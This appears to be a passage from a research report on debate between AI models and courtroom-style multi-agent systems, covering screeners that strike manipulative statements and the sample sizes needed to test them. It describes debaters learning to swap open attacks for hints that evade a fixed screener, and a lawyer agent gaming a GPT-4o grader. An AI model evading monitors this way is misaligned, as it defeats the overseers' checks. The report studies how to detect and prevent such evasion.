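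The same charge would hardly affect a well-founded objection. If removing a misleading remark is worth 8 points and the screener sustains 90% of such objections, each objection gains 7.2 points on average, and the charge subtracts only 0.1. The designer would still need to cap the number of objections, because even well-founded ones use computing time.

### Wording that gets past a fixed screener

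A debater in training learns which wordings the screener strikes. Suppose that each time the screener strikes one of Bob's attacks on Alice's record, he loses as much reward as he would from a 5-percentage-point drop in his chance of winning. He can make the attack openly or hint at it.

| Wording | Gain if it reaches the judge | Chance that the screener strikes it | Average gain after the penalty |
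|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice misread a table in an earlier debate" | 10 points | 95% | −4.25 points |
| "Readers who know Alice will want to check her figures" | 6 points | 20% | +3.8 points |

Training would teach Bob to replace the open attack with hints. The screener would then strike fewer of his sentences, and he could appear to be obeying the rules.

To make the hint unprofitable, the designer would have to raise the penalty above 24 points. But the screener also strikes 5% of proper statements. If a 24-point penalty applied to those too, debaters would lose an average of 1.2 points for each proper statement they made, and an honest debater could learn to say less.

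A second screener that takes no part in training can reveal whether debaters have learned to evade the first. Suppose the training screener's strikes fall from 10% of turns to 1%, while the second screener still finds violations in 8%. The debaters have then learned to evade the training screener instead of following the rule. The designer can use the second screener's findings to improve the first, but should not reward debaters for passing the second, or they will learn to evade it too. People should also read a sample of the turns, since two similar models may miss the same hints.

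### Existing courtroom-style systems

Several research groups have built AI systems that resemble courtrooms. They mostly reproduce the stages and roles of a trial without enforcing rules about what the factfinder may use.

*Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SimCourt, which simulates Chinese criminal trials in five stages, from preparation to the defendant's final statement. Models play the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and stenographer. Three people with legal qualifications compared its transcripts with those of 20 real trials and preferred the simulated judge's overall performance in 19.

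SimCourt did worse at following the rules. The simulated prosecutor's questioning was more lawful than the real prosecutor's in only 8 of the 20 trials, less lawful in 3 and about equal in the rest. In one trial, the simulated prosecutor asked leading questions. The simulated judge then closed the evidence stage without ruling on the evidence, whereas the real judge had formally accepted it as valid.

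SimCourt's procedure improved its predictions of sentences. Across 200 cases, it correctly predicted whether the real court had granted probation 73% of the time, compared with 50.5% without the simulated trial. This measures agreement with the court, which may itself have been wrong.

A similar system for civil cases lets the defendant object to the claimant's evidence, but no ruling in its procedure keeps that evidence from the judge. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the system on 100 Chinese cases, using another model to score each judgment against the real one. The staged trial raised the average score from 5.11 to 5.19 in the main configuration, and by about a third of a point with two other models as judge.

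The judge in this system relies on summaries of the earlier stages instead of a full transcript. When the researchers used a smaller model to write the summaries for 30 cases, the average score fell from 5.47 to 5.00. A summary that omits a fact can have the same effect as excluding it, without any objection or ruling.

*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a system for checking claims about COVID-19 that filters evidence before the debate. PROClaim scores each item from 0 to 1 for relevance and for credibility, then multiplies the two scores. It admits items with a product above 0.5, discards those at 0.1 or below, and marks the rest as disputed. An item that scores 0.7 on both scales gets 0.49, so it is marked as disputed.

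This filter resembles the rules on relevance and expert evidence but has no equivalent of Rule 403. It admits a relevant passage from a credible source even if the passage is likely to mislead the judge.

PROClaim classified 81.7% of 120 claims correctly, compared with 71.7% for a simpler debate. The filter's contribution is unknown because the two systems differed in many ways and all four experiments that removed a component left the filter on. A single call to GPT-5-mini with retrieved evidence got 85.8% right, five more claims than PROClaim.

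PROClaim also has a burden of proof, because it counts a claim as supported if the judges cannot reach a decision. This rule probably raised its score, since one of its three judges often answered "inconclusive" when the claim was true.

Other systems borrow different parts of a trial. *SAMVAD* (2025) simulates Indian courts. A judge agent instructs a panel of other agents on the law and the standard of proof, and the panel deliberates after reading the instructions and both sides' arguments. *When AIs Judge AIs* (2025), a survey of automated evaluation, describes a grader that hears from a critic acting as prosecutor and a defender acting as defence lawyer.

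Some systems train the advocates, which makes the risk of evasion more immediate. In *ASP2LJ* (2025), GPT-4o scored the lawyers' arguments out of 15 for use of the law, logic and depth of analysis. Training then favoured the highest-scoring argument over the lowest. None of these criteria depended on whether the argument led to the right judgment, so a lawyer could improve its score by learning what GPT-4o rates highly.

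Extra stages can also reduce accuracy. In *L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), models with different expert roles discussed questions about Japanese law and then voted. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy tended to fall with more rounds. The models were cooperating, not competing, so the result may not apply to debate, but it is a reason to test each added stage.

Comparing an AI verdict with a human one is a weak test of a rule. In October 2025, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok served as jurors in a mock trial at UNC School of Law and acquitted a fictional defendant. The judge in the real case on which the trial was based had convicted. The disagreement doesn't show which verdict was wrong, so a test of the rules needs questions with known answers.

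### Testing a rule on both sides

A fair test would apply the same manipulation to the true side in some debates and to the false side in others, as Liu and colleagues did, and run both versions with and without the rule. It would also include debates without manipulation, where the rule can't help and could do harm by striking something proper.

These invented figures show why the test has to measure both accuracy and the shift towards the manipulated side. The shift is half the difference between the last two accuracy columns.

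| | Correct verdicts, plain debate | Correct verdicts, true side manipulates | Correct verdicts, false side manipulates | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 60.0% | 68.6% | 51.4% | 8.6 points |
| Rule that strikes only manipulation | 60.0% | 64.3% | 55.7% | 4.3 points |
| Rule that also strikes good evidence | 54.0% | 58.3% | 49.7% | 4.3 points |

The two rules would look equally good if the test measured only the shift, and the first rule would look useless if the test measured only average accuracy, because that rule hurts the true side as much as the false side. It improves accuracy only when false sides manipulate more than true ones, so designers also need to know how often each side manipulates after training.

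The test should use manipulations that the rules cover, such as attacks on the opponent's record, false premises in questions and unsupported claims in closings. Most of the manipulations in the 369-person study were not covered by the rules. Both versions of the debate should also let the opponent reply, because a rule is worth imposing only if it adds something to a competent reply.

The debaters should train with the screener in place before the test, so that they have had a chance to learn to evade it.

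### How many participants the test needs

Liu and colleagues reported a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2 points with 369 participants, which gives a rough idea of the sample size needed. Half the interval's width is 5.65 points, and dividing that by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 2.88 points.

Now suppose one group of n people judges debates without the rule and another group of n judges them with it. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, and the variances of two independent groups add. The standard error of the difference between the two shifts is therefore

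2.88 × √(2 × 369/n).

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). Halving the shift reduces it by 4.3 points, so

n = 2 × 369 × (2.8 × 2.88/4.3)² ≈ 2,600.

The test needs about 2,600 people in each group, or 5,200 in total. Liu and colleagues paid participants $4.50 for about 15 minutes, so basic pay at that rate would come to about $23,400. If the rule eliminated the shift, 650 people per group would be enough.

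The calculation assumes the same mix of debates as in the original study, where the plan was for a fifth of participants to read plain debates. Those readers add almost nothing to the estimate of the shift, but without them the new test couldn't measure wrongful strikes. With 2,600 people per group, the test would also have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 percentage points in overall accuracy.

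The true number is probably higher, because the original interval reflects differences between readers but not between stories. With about 295 readers of manipulated debates and nearly even votes, chance alone would give a standard error of 0.5/√295, or 2.9 points. That accounts for the whole interval, but the study used only four stories, and a manipulation may work better in some than in others.

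If the rule's effect on the shift varies between stories with a standard deviation of τ points, and both groups read debates about the same S stories, this variation adds τ²/S to the variance of the difference. Reducing that term requires more stories, not just more participants.

| Variation in the rule's effect between stories (τ) | People per group with 4 stories | People per group with 40 stories |
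|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2,600 | 2,600 |
| 2 points | 4,500 | 2,700 |
| 3 points | 57,000 | 2,900 |
| 4 points | No number is enough | 3,100 |

The figures for four stories are optimistic, because four stories give a poor estimate of τ. Money would therefore be better spent on writing more stories than on recruiting more people to read the same ones. Model judges could cheaply read every version of all 40 stories in paired runs, but the results would apply only to those models.
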